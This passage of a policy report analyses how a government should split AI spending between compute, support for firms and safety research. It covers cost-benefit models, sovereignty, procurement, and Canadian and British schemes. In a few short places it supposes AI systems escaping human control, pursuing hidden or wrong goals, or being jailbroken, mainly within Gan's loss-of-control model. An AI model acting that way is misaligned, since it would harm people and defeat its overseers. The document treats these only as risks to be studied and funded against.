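The best plan funds the six £10 million blocks with the largest benefits. It allocates £30 million to compute, £10 million to innovation support and £20 million to safety research, for a total benefit of £154 million. The last block funded in each area yields £18 million, £22 million and £20 million respectively, which is as close to equal as blocks of this size allow.

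Moving a block of funding from compute to safety research would leave the country £8 million worse off under this plan, because the next safety block yields £10 million and the compute block it replaces yields £18 million. This is true even though safety has the highest average return, at £30 million per block against £24 million for compute. Safety research may well be a bargain because it is neglected, but only if there are people to hire and useful projects for them to do.

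### Where the rule breaks down

Governments often can't buy compute in £10 million blocks, so they have to compare whole plans for spending the budget. Suppose the budget is £60 million and the smallest useful machine costs £50 million. The machine yields 97, and spending the remaining £10 million on safety research yields 40, for a total of 137. Without the machine, the best division between firms and safety research yields 120, so the machine is worth buying. If the machine costs £60 million, it takes the whole budget and yields only 106, so the government should not buy it. Applying the rule block by block would put £30 million into compute, which is too little to buy the machine at either price. Governments can avoid this problem by renting compute, at a price that depends on the market for chips.

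Benefits also arrive at different times. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, £100 million of benefit ten years from now is worth about £71 million today, which lowers the value of slow research. Safety research may also have a deadline. In Gan's example, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three of the 18 months. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage, but a result that arrives in month 19 is too late to reduce any of it.

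The table also treats the columns as independent, which is wrong if a safety team has no chips for its experiments. Funding either the team or the chips alone could look like a poor investment even when funding both would be a good one, so officials should cost them as one proposal.

Spending on one use can also make another's job harder. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and split it between performance and safety while they race for a prize. For identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when

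θ > α/β

Here θ is the percentage by which a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster, if safety spending stays the same. α and β measure how much extra compute improves safety and performance. If it improves both equally, cheaper compute is dangerous whenever θ is above 1. A small subsidy to just one developer can also reduce safety, but a very large one lets that developer get far enough ahead of its rivals to take more care. Nobody has a reliable value for θ. The warning applies to public compute for companies that build the most advanced models, and hardly at all to a university group that studies crop disease.

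The hardest problem is that jobs, sovereignty and lower risk have no common unit. A break-even calculation avoids having to price everything. Suppose that moving £10 million from firms to safety research would eliminate 50 jobs and reduce the chance of a £10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving is £10 million, or £200,000 per job lost. A minister may not know what a job is worth but can probably say whether it is more than £200,000. The 0.1-point estimate will be the least reliable number, so the calculation is worth repeating with a tenth of it. The break-even value drops to £20,000 per job, and the minister's answer may change.

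### Questions to ask of each proposal

The table should include only benefits that would not occur without the funding. For a compute subsidy, officials should estimate how much computing the recipients would have bought at full price. For a safety team, they should find out whether the companies already run the same tests and share the results.

*Who else would pay?* Investors may fund a start-up with paying customers, and AI companies will fix many faults in their own products. A small country can also read Britain's published evaluations for free. If every government relied on the others for tests, nobody would do them, but a small country can get more from its money by starting with work that no one else is likely to do, such as testing models in its own language or against its own power grid.

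*How fast can the money be spent?* Construction often runs late. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews public reports on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and finds delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks in 12% of them. The rate was 25% in France and the Netherlands and 18% in Japan. The common causes were politics, regulation and shortages of money, energy, staff or chips. The true rates are probably higher, since owners don't always announce their problems. A safety institute can also be slow to spend its money if it can't hire. A budget line that can use only half its money in the first year should get only half that year.

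Forecasts of AI progress may be wrong, so officials should estimate the benefits of each option twice, once for fast progress and once for slow. A team that tests current models for hacking skills is useful in both cases, but a large computer designed for one way of training models may be valuable in one case and nearly idle in the other.

*Can the government reverse it?* Spending that is easy to reverse can be worth choosing even when its expected benefit is somewhat lower. The government can let a rental contract end or close a grant programme to new applicants. Data centres and loan guarantees are harder to reverse, because a half-built data centre has little resale value and a guarantee may bind the government for many years.

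### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government can buy a £100 million computer now or decide in a year. By then it will know whether demand is high or low, which are equally likely at present. The computer will yield £180 million of benefit if demand is high and £40 million if it is low. If demand is high, waiting reduces the benefit by £10 million.

Buy now: ½ × £180m + ½ × £40m − £100m = £10m

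Wait: ½ × (£170m − £100m) + ½ × £0 = £35m

Buying now is worthwhile, but waiting is better by £25 million, because the government avoids the purchase if demand is low. This gain is called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. It depends on the government learning about demand during the year and losing little by waiting. If waiting would lose more than £60 million of the benefit in the high case, the government should buy now. While it waits, the government could rent some chips, which would reduce the loss from delay and show how many people want to use them.

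Option value can also favour spending early. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI models will soon acquire a dangerous new ability. If that happens, an existing safety team could use £50 million of emergency money to prevent £400 million of harm. A government that had to start from nothing would prevent only £100 million of harm with the same money, because hiring staff and arranging access to models takes time. Having the team ready is therefore worth one-fifth of the £300 million difference, or £60 million. If the team costs £10 million, it is worth funding even though it will probably never face the emergency. It would break even if the chance of the emergency were one in thirty.

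### The sovereignty argument

Governments often justify funding compute and companies by appealing to sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it relies on. Their best argument came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The shutdown was brief, but a hospital that depended on either model would have lost it overnight.

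In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) reports that the European Union has asked Washington to guarantee its access to advanced chips and models but has received no such promise. Safety work is also exposed to US decisions. *Locked in*, a report from the British think tank IPPR, says the United States has asked companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

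The strongest form of the argument for domestic computing is that a country needs enough to keep essential services running and to make threats of regulation believable, but doesn't need to match the United States. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that others can disregard a country's rules "precisely when they matter most" if it has no capacity to fall back on. Private buyers won't provide that capacity, which is a market failure. Each picks the supplier that suits it and ignores the harm a simultaneous failure would do to everyone else.

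The counterargument is that a national data centre full of foreign chips shifts a country's dependence to the companies that supply them. Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48% of the projects in their data by investment value, and 56% of the AI projects. They could confirm a domestic operator for only 11% of the total value, although 36% had no identified operator. Every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs.

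Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examined the "sovereign" products of five large American companies in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and concluded that these often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. They give the example of Kazakhstan, where American export controls on chips delayed the country's first supercomputer. Reiners also thinks the fear of a deliberate cut-off is overblown. He argues that the June order was a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) and that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies.

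The reply is right that buying chips doesn't make a country independent, but it omits how quickly each kind of dependence can do harm. A company can switch off an online model in hours. Installed chips keep working after an export ban, but will break or go out of date over several years. If a domestic operator runs open-weight models on those chips, the country has time to find another supplier. A data centre run by an American company gives much less protection, and a machine whose users mostly call foreign models over the internet gives none.

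This favours a limited purchase, which the budget should list separately as insurance. The government can identify the services that must survive a cut-off and work out how much computing they need. If a cut-off has a 5% chance each year and would cost £400 million, full protection is worth about £20 million a year. Sharing the capacity with allies may make it cheaper. IPPR doubts that Britain can control an essential part of the supply chain alone and recommends working with other middle-sized powers.

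### Why budgets lean towards buildings and firms

Companies that sell chips have promoted the sovereignty argument heavily. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Paris audience in 2023 that every country needed its own "sovereign AI". Meinhardt and colleagues call Huang and Nvidia a primary driver and beneficiary of the idea. They cite reports that sovereign AI brings in roughly $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue, and they count 25 countries where the company has led or supported building what it calls AI factories. This is evidence of successful marketing, though it doesn't prove that any government bought too many chips. However, no company of comparable size earns billions when a government pays for evaluations.

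Visibility probably also favours compute and innovation support over safety research. A minister can open a data centre or visit a start-up and count the jobs before the next election, but a safety team's best result may be that an accident does not happen. Canada's 2024 package, which allocated more than 95% to compute and firms, is consistent with this explanation, but also with a sincere belief that they would do the most good.

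British decisions fit this pattern less well. A new government shelved the large machine in Edinburgh, and in October 2026 ministers gave the AI Security Institute another £120 million. Alarming news about hacking or biological weapons can evidently draw attention to safety too, and may pull money towards whichever threat is in the headlines. One defence is to have someone other than the supplier estimate how many people will use a proposed machine. Another is to publish the expected benefits of every budget line before ministers announce it, so that auditors can later check them against the results.

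## How large the safety share should be

Nobody knows the marginal benefits of each kind of spending, so governments can't set the safety share by equalising them. Some scientists have instead proposed a minimum share for every funder, and some economists have calculated how much lowering the risk of a catastrophe would be worth. Both approaches produce figures far above what governments spend, though some of the reasoning is weaker than the figures make it seem.

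### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposal comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), who in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* called on "major tech companies and public funders" to devote at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets to safety and ethical use. The first version came out a week before Britain's 2023 summit on AI risks, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. IDAIS (2023), a group of Chinese and Western AI scientists, asked leading developers to commit the same minimum share and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research "in at least the same proportion".

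Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons for spending more on safety research. Only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Many safety problems don't go away when companies train bigger models, so they need research of their own. Few people had worked on these problems, so more research might bring quick progress. Being unprepared would also do far more harm than preparing too early.

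These are good reasons to spend more than the field was getting, but they don't explain why the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The authors describe a third as "comparable to" what funders spend on AI capabilities, which is a principle of rough parity. They don't estimate what the money would achieve.

A government that follows the one-third proposal also has to work out which spending it applies to. Suppose a £1 billion AI budget has £600 million for chips, £200 million to help firms adopt AI and £200 million for research. A third of the research money is £67 million, or 6.7% of the budget. If the chips are for researchers and count as R&D, the safety money rises to £267 million. The definition of safety matters just as much. Bengio and colleagues include work on bias and on defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Britain's October 2026 package meets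 the one-third share if all its security programmes count as safety, but not if only the AI Security Institute does.

Some critics think that harms already happening, such as discrimination by algorithms, should get the money first. Bengio and colleagues reply that present and future risks often have similar causes and solutions, so nobody has to choose. That is true of some research. A method for finding out why a model made a decision could help a rejected loan applicant as well as someone looking for hidden goals in a more powerful model. But a study of biased hiring software won't show whether a model can help design a virus, and the same pound can't pay for both. The critics are right that present harms have victims who can be counted. Many of those victims mainly need the law enforced, which is a job for regulators and courts with their own budgets. Where research is needed, it should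 compete for safety money on the harm it would prevent per pound, whether that harm is present or future.

Outsiders can check whether a fixed share is being met, though this helps only if someone does. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its compute over four years to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. It disbanded the team ten months later, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field's funding and research. A line in a public budget is harder to abandon quietly, because the legislature has to approve it every year.

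### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from AI is at least that high. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

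In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The danger arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the lower risk helps. This gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which 1% more spending lowers that risk, δ is the risk that remains, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With η at 0.01, δ at 1% and v at 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so the person should spend a little under 1.8% of income.

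The full model also needs to know how quickly extra spending stops helping. Jones's risk curve, slightly rearranged, is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^X

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which Jones sets at 1%. Money can remove at most a fraction φ of it, set at one half. X is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate, also one half. Future generations count for nothing in the main case. The table gives the best yearly spending under these assumptions and when Jones changes one of them at a time.

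| Assumption changed | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

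The main result fails a simple cost-benefit check, at least in the March 2025 draft. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing all of the removable risk, which is half a percentage point, is worth $50,000 per person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, and this removes only two-thirds of that risk. Over ten years, it would cost about $134,000 per person for a benefit of about $33,000.

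The problem appears to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption. When ten years of lost consumption are counted, optimal spending in the main case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk is above roughly 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the optimal amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so the corrected model can still justify enormous spending. But the optimal amount depends much more on the risk estimate than the published range suggests.

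Neither version is very informative about a safety institute, because the model is about spending trillions, including the output lost by slowing things down, as in the pandemic. On Jones's curve, the first $1 billion of American money would remove only about one part in 40,000 of the removable risk, because the curve assumes that the first dollars are hardly more effective than later ones. A government that funds the best projects first should do better. If the first $1 billion removed one part in a thousand of that risk, it would be worth about $17 billion to Americans alone. The safety share of a national AI budget depends on how much risk this first billion would remove, which nobody has measured.

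A second model has a similar gap. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid extinction, even using the AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk. They conclude that underinvestment in safety research is "colossal". But they assume that the payment makes a good outcome certain, which no amount of research can do. Their method therefore gives the most that safety could be worth, which is a poor guide to a budget. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the assumption that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would have reason to harm people at all. If it often wouldn't, both models start from too high a risk.

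### Why early spending wins in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks how one AI company should divide its compute over the 18 months in which its models go from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. At full speed, the company uses 50% of its compute to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. Gan puts the chance that humans lose control of AI during this period at 75%, and takes both this figure and the racing model from an AI Futures Project scenario.

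Safety research builds knowledge, and knowledge lowers the danger in every later month. A month of work at the 5% share cuts all later danger by about 8%. More compute helps, but with sharply diminishing returns:

Learning speed = ½ + ½√(safety share / 5%)

Half of the learning happens without dedicated compute, such as when the company studies models already in use. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5% to 35% doesn't quite double the speed.

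Gan then lets a regulator take compute from customers for safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their service over the period. If the safety share stays constant, it can be as high as 14.8% within that limit, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51%. If the chance starts at 25% rather than 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

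Spending on safety early works better for two reasons. First, knowledge gained in the first month protects people for the other 17, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the models' development. Second, customers lose less when compute is diverted early. The company's stock of chips doubles every six months, so a third of it at the start is fewer chips than 5% at the end, and the early models are less useful.

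The second reason depends on the questionable assumption, made in the main version of the model, that learning depends on the safety team's share of the chips, not on how many it has. Under this assumption, 5% of a small stock yields as much learning as 5% of a stock eight times as large. Gan notes that much of the effect of chip growth disappears if learning also rises with the number of chips. The first reason would remain. Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period before waiting could be the better choice in the model.

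Another objection to safety spending is that some of it speeds up the development of more capable models. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF, and companies now routinely use it to make AI products more useful. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 papers on RLHF from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025.

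Gan tests this by assuming each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. With a constant safety share of 14.5%, the chance of catastrophe rises only from 58.1% to 58.7%, still far below 75%. Spillovers of that size therefore matter little in this model, though they could matter more in a race between companies, which the model leaves out. A public funder can choose work that gives developers little help, such as testing whether a model can break into computer networks, and can ask applicants for larger projects how their results might speed up development.

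Gan's shares of 50%, 5% and 45% don't suit a national budget, because they are assumptions about how one company uses its chips. A government has no chips serving customers that it could borrow. The model also omits salaries, which take up most of a safety institute's money. The shares are uncertain even for a company. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, close to the assumed 5%. But Anthropic's accounts suggest that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of that year, well below the assumed 45%.

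The argument for starting early applies to a national budget better than the numbers do, because results from public research also last. But a ministry can't move a third of its AI budget to safety in the first month, the way a company can reassign chips, since new institutes tend to spend slowly.

### What the world spends now

No one publishes a reliable total for safety research, but the main parts can be estimated. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the largest philanthropic funders. Their giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting when one funder gives to another. The 2026 figure includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), though this may include work on other catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation is expected to give another $250 million, but it had not published a list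 of its safety grants by November.

Governments spend much less. The British, American and Canadian institutes together get roughly $100 million a year. Adding the other institutes and research grants probably brings the public total to a few hundred million dollars at most. Manifund's figures put philanthropy well ahead of government funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, but it counts only grants that could be listed individually, which leaves out much of what the large donors give.

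Company spending is the hardest to see. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If three-quarters of that was for research, and safety's share was 6%, as in the week Anthropic measured, safety compute cost about $250 million for the quarter, or $1 billion a year. This is a very rough estimate, but it suggests that one company's safety work may cost more than all governments' safety work combined. Less encouragingly, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of Anthropic's published research has fallen steadily, though the company may simply be publishing more about its products.

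Worldwide spending is therefore probably a few billion dollars a year. Philanthropy and governments together account for about $2 billion, or a quarter of 1% of what five large technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

Some critics say the field has enough money but too few people and ideas. Some evidence supports them. Coefficient Giving has begun advertising for founders to start new safety organisations, which it wouldn't need to do if many good ones were already seeking funding. A small fund for research on AI systems that accept correction supported only eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, although that could reflect either weak proposals or too little money.

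Other evidence suggests the opposite. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn set up, expected to recommend $14–28 million of grants in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. Its evaluators evidently found more worth funding than they had expected, or lowered their standards.

AI may also be easing the shortage of safety researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a test of reproducing published research, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The agents had a score to improve, which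 many safety problems lack, and someone still has to decide which problems matter. But where a score exists, a small team with money for compute can now do far more than its size suggests. The shortage is therefore a stronger reason to increase a safety budget over several years and put more of it into compute than to keep the budget small.

### Whether companies should pay

AI companies create the risk and have far more money than any safety institute, so it seems fair for them to pay, but they won't pay enough voluntarily. Trout points out that a company can lose no more than it owns, which gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more. A serious accident at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, and each company ignores the harm to its rivals.

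A government can tax AI companies to pay for safety research. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should do this. A 0.1% levy on the $828 billion that the five companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $828 million, probably more than all governments now spend on safety research. No single country could collect all of it, because the companies build in many places and could move some projects. Companies can also contribute directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are among the backers of a research fund of more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

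There is a good case for making companies pay through a levy, but the necessary research would cost just as much. Whoever pays, someone independent should choose what to test, because companies would otherwise be tempted to fund the tests they expect to pass.

### The free-rider problem and pooling

Jones's typical person doesn't have to worry about free riders, because everyone in the model spends the same amount. Countries don't. Suppose a US$1 billion research programme would be worth US$20 billion to the world, and a country would receive 2% of the benefits:

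2% × $20 billion = $0.4 billion

The country would lose $0.6 billion by paying for the programme alone, although the world would gain $19 billion. If every country reasons this way and none receives more than 5% of the benefits, no country funds it. Economists call this free-riding, because each country hopes to benefit from research that others pay for.

Pooling changes the calculation because each country pays only part of the cost but still gets its full 2% of the benefit. The table assumes that members are the same size and share the cost equally.

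| Countries in the pool | Cost to each | Benefit to each | Net gain to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000m | $400m | −$600m |
| 3 | $333m | $400m | $67m |
| 10 | $100m | $400m | $300m |
| 50 (the whole world) | $20m | $400m | $380m |

Three countries are enough to make the programme worthwhile, so they can start a pool without waiting for a worldwide treaty. But each member would gain even more by leaving if the others kept funding the programme. In a pool of ten, a country that leaves saves $100 million. If the programme then shrinks by a tenth, the country loses only $40 million of benefit, so it ends up $60 million better off.

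Conditional promises can fix this. A country gains from contributing when

b × R × (1 + m) > 1

where b is its share of the benefits, R is the world's return on each dollar, and m is the extra money that others put in for each dollar the country contributes. With b at 2% and R at 20, the country needs the others to add more than $1.50 for every dollar of its own. In the pool of ten they add $9, so each dollar it contributes brings it $4 of benefit, as long as the others really would withhold their money if it left. This is easier to arrange if the results stay open to everyone, since the pool doesn't have to police who uses them. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the IDAIS scientists also consider safety a common good that deserves public and private money, with the results widely shared.

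Free-riding doesn't justify spending nothing. Even without matching money, a country that receives 2% of the benefits should pay for projects that return more than $50 to the world for each dollar spent, and the earliest projects in a neglected field may return that much. It should also pay for work whose benefits stay mostly at home. Free-riding also doesn't fully explain the small American budget, because a country that receives a quarter of the benefits would gain $4 billion after paying for the whole $1 billion programme itself.

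With pooling, governments could also agree on a world total and divide it in proportion to each country's share of the benefits, using national income as a rough guide. This would be more useful than copying a percentage. If they matched the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to give in 2026, a country with 2% of world income, such as Canada, would owe $37 million (about C$50 million) a year. That is five times what the Canadian institute originally received each year, and about 5% of the annual total for Canada's two AI packages if they are spread over five years. The world total would still be a judgement, but ministers could debate it by asking which research is missing and what it would cost.

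## Buying shared compute

Compute makes up more than half of both the Canadian and British totals, so a bad compute purchase can waste more money than a mistake in any other part of an AI budget. Before buying, a ministry needs to know who will use the compute. It then has to decide how to provide it and how much to provide, set rules for sharing the hours, and pay to run and replace the equipment.

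### Who needs it, and for what

Training a large model uses hundreds or thousands of connected chips for weeks. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, may take eight chips for a day. Inference, which runs a finished model for its users, has to continue day and night. A supercomputer that queues jobs suits training and fine-tuning but is no use to a start-up whose customers expect an answer in seconds. Officials should therefore ask likely users about the size, length and timing of their jobs as well as the total hours.

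The government's Sovereign AI unit offers start-ups time on Britain's AI Research Resource, the public network that includes Isambard-AI. In the first three months of the offer, it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million accelerator-hours, according to its *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips provide about 48 million hours a year, so the requests were equivalent to using the whole machine for 17 months. The average request would keep 38 chips busy for a year. The unit responded by doubling the start-ups' compute.

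These figures overstate what the firms need, because the hours are free and applicants who expect a cut have an incentive to ask for double. It would be better to ask applicants how much they would want if they had to pay a tenth of the cost. The total will be lower than 67 million hours, but probably still more than Britain can supply.

The pilot of America's National AI Research Resource also had more good applicants than it could supply with computing time. In 2024 it gave its first 35 projects time on existing computers. Twenty-seven projects used machines funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and eight used Energy Department systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. In FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*, the NSF's director said reviewers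 had rated 50 projects positively but that the resources to scale them didn't exist yet. If the 50 include the 35 winners, 30% of the positively rated projects were not chosen.

Using existing machines let the pilot start quickly, but one of them, the Summit supercomputer, shut down before the end of that year. For the second round, the pilot also turned to companies, and MeriTalk lists Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic among the contributors. The American government has since made much greater use of company contributions. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports US$2.4 billion of company tools and credits for a federal research consortium. Such donations save public money, but the donors decide which chips and models researchers get and when the offer ends.

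### Four ways to provide it

| Form | What the government pays for | Who bears the cost of idle chips | Typical wait for the first hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned supercomputer | Chips, building, power and staff | The government | About two years |
| Bulk rental from private clouds | Hours on other people's chips | The government, if it reserves them | Weeks or months |
| Vouchers for users | Part of each user's cloud bill | Mostly the cloud company | Months, mainly to assess applications |
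| Guarantees or co-investment for private data centres | Losses, or a share of the building cost | Shared, depending on the contract | Two years or more |

Canada uses three of the four methods. The government divided its original C$2 billion into up to C$1 billion for public infrastructure, C$700 million for investment in private data centres and C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing (Government of Canada, *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity*, 2024).

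A **state-owned supercomputer** gives the government the most control, but it is slow to set up. Under its *Program guide*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada offers up to about C$890 million over seven years to design, build and operate Canada's machine. Only universities and non-profit bodies can lead a bid, and the winner should aim to offer significant service within 18 months of signing. Applications closed on 1 June 2026. If the department signs an agreement in January 2027 and the winner meets that target, researchers will get their first computing hours in mid-2028, more than four years after the budget that first funded the programme.

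The EU's AI factories combine public supercomputers with advice and training for start-ups. By late 2025 the EU had selected 19 of them. Their 2025 access rules set target waits ranging from two working days for a small trial to ten for the largest requests. That is far quicker than most grant schemes, and possible only because the machines are already running. The planned gigafactories are closer to co-investment, since private partners would provide much of the money. Under the European Commission's 2025 plan, each would have about 100,000 advanced chips.

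**Bulk rental** gets users started sooner. India's government asked private data-centre companies to bid to supply chips at agreed prices, and it pays up to 40% of the user's bill. By late 2025 it had assembled a pool of more than 38,000 chips without owning any of them. The average subsidised price was about ₹65 an hour (roughly 75 US cents), but that average includes chips much weaker than Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, so it isn't a fair comparison with H100 prices elsewhere.

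Renting compute requires skilled buyers. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) lists advertised hourly prices for one chip, the H200, ranging from US$2.09 to US$13.78 in November 2026. The offers differ in networking, terms and availability, but US$100 million buys about 48 million hours at the lowest price and 7 million at the highest. Chips are also hard to find. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of those for the newer B200, although many of the other listings gave no stock information.

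**Vouchers** let each user choose a supplier, which suits firms with very different needs. But they add customers without adding chips, so in a shortage some of the subsidy ends up as higher prices for everyone. **Guarantees and co-investment** can add chips, but only if the data centre would not have gone ahead without them.

Many countries could sensibly combine a modest public machine for research, short rental contracts until it opens, and vouchers for firms that need inference. Very small countries may do better to buy a share of a neighbour's machine. The NSF is trying something similar within the United States, with hubs that share computing through partnerships with state and local governments.

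### Canada's Compute Access Fund

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, the best-documented voucher scheme, has grown from C$300 million to C$1 billion since the government announced it in December 2024. Its results so far show that demand and money are not enough to make such a scheme work.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Program Guide* (2025) limited the first phase to companies with fewer than 500 employees, a Canadian research team, and either revenue or a first large round of venture capital. Each project needed between C$100,000 and C$5 million in eligible computing costs. The fund paid two-thirds of the cost of computing in Canada and half the cost of computing abroad. At the November 2026 H100 prices, a C$5 million project would get roughly 35 to 50 chips for three years, enough to fine-tune models and serve customers but far too few to train a leading model.

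The fund reimburses firms after they have paid the cloud company, so a firm short of cash may struggle to use it. Some firms also have to repay the money, because the department gives non-repayable support only to projects with strong benefits for Canada. Applicants need a computing contract already in place or nearly so. This keeps out fanciful proposals, but like Shenzhen's subsidy, it also favours firms that would have bought the computing anyway. Asking each applicant for last year's computing bill, and paying a higher rate on spending above that amount, would reduce the problem.

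The first call closed on 31 July 2025, and the department aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days. The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first awards, C$66 million for 44 projects, on 12 May 2026, about 190 business days after the call closed. Another 45 firms got more than C$52 million in November 2026, nearly 16 months after the close. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at over C$118 million for 89 firms. The process was evidently slow, though some applicants may have had private offers before the announcements.

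The wait mattered because prices rose. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract went from US$1.70 in October 2025 to US$2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. A fixed award therefore bought 28% fewer hours in March than in October.

The minister responsible called the fund "oversubscribed" in BetaKit's *Feds announce $66 million for 44 businesses through AI Compute Access Fund*. Yet almost two years after announcing it, the government had committed only 39% of the original C$300 million. Evidently the fund lacked either people to assess applications or applications good enough to pass, and the extra C$700 million solves neither problem. *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the expanded fund runs until March 2030. To commit the remaining C$882 million by then, officials would have to make about 220 more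 awards of the maximum size, or 665 of the average size so far.

The second phase also changes the subsidy. BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access* (2026) reports that the fund now pays up to 80% of the bill if the provider is Canadian-owned and up to 50% for other eligible services. In the first phase, customers using an American cloud company's data centre in Canada got the two-thirds rate because the data centre counted as Canadian. They will presumably get up to 50% now. Telecompaper reports that the first call under the new terms is for health and life sciences, with applications due on 4 January 2027.

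The wider gap between the two rates weakens competition on price. Suppose an American-owned cloud charges C$100 for a job, and the firm and the government each pay C$50. A Canadian-owned provider could charge C$250 for the same job and the firm would still pay C$50, but the government would pay C$200. Under the old rates, the Canadian-owned provider could charge only C$150 before the American-owned one became cheaper for the firm.

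Paying extra may be worthwhile as insurance against a cut-off, but the government should decide how much extra. The simplest protection is a maximum price per accelerator-hour, above which the subsidy stops. Setting that maximum requires a trustworthy market price, which is becoming easier to find. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that the exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rental prices, which would give AI compute its first public reference price.

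### The cost of an accelerator-hour

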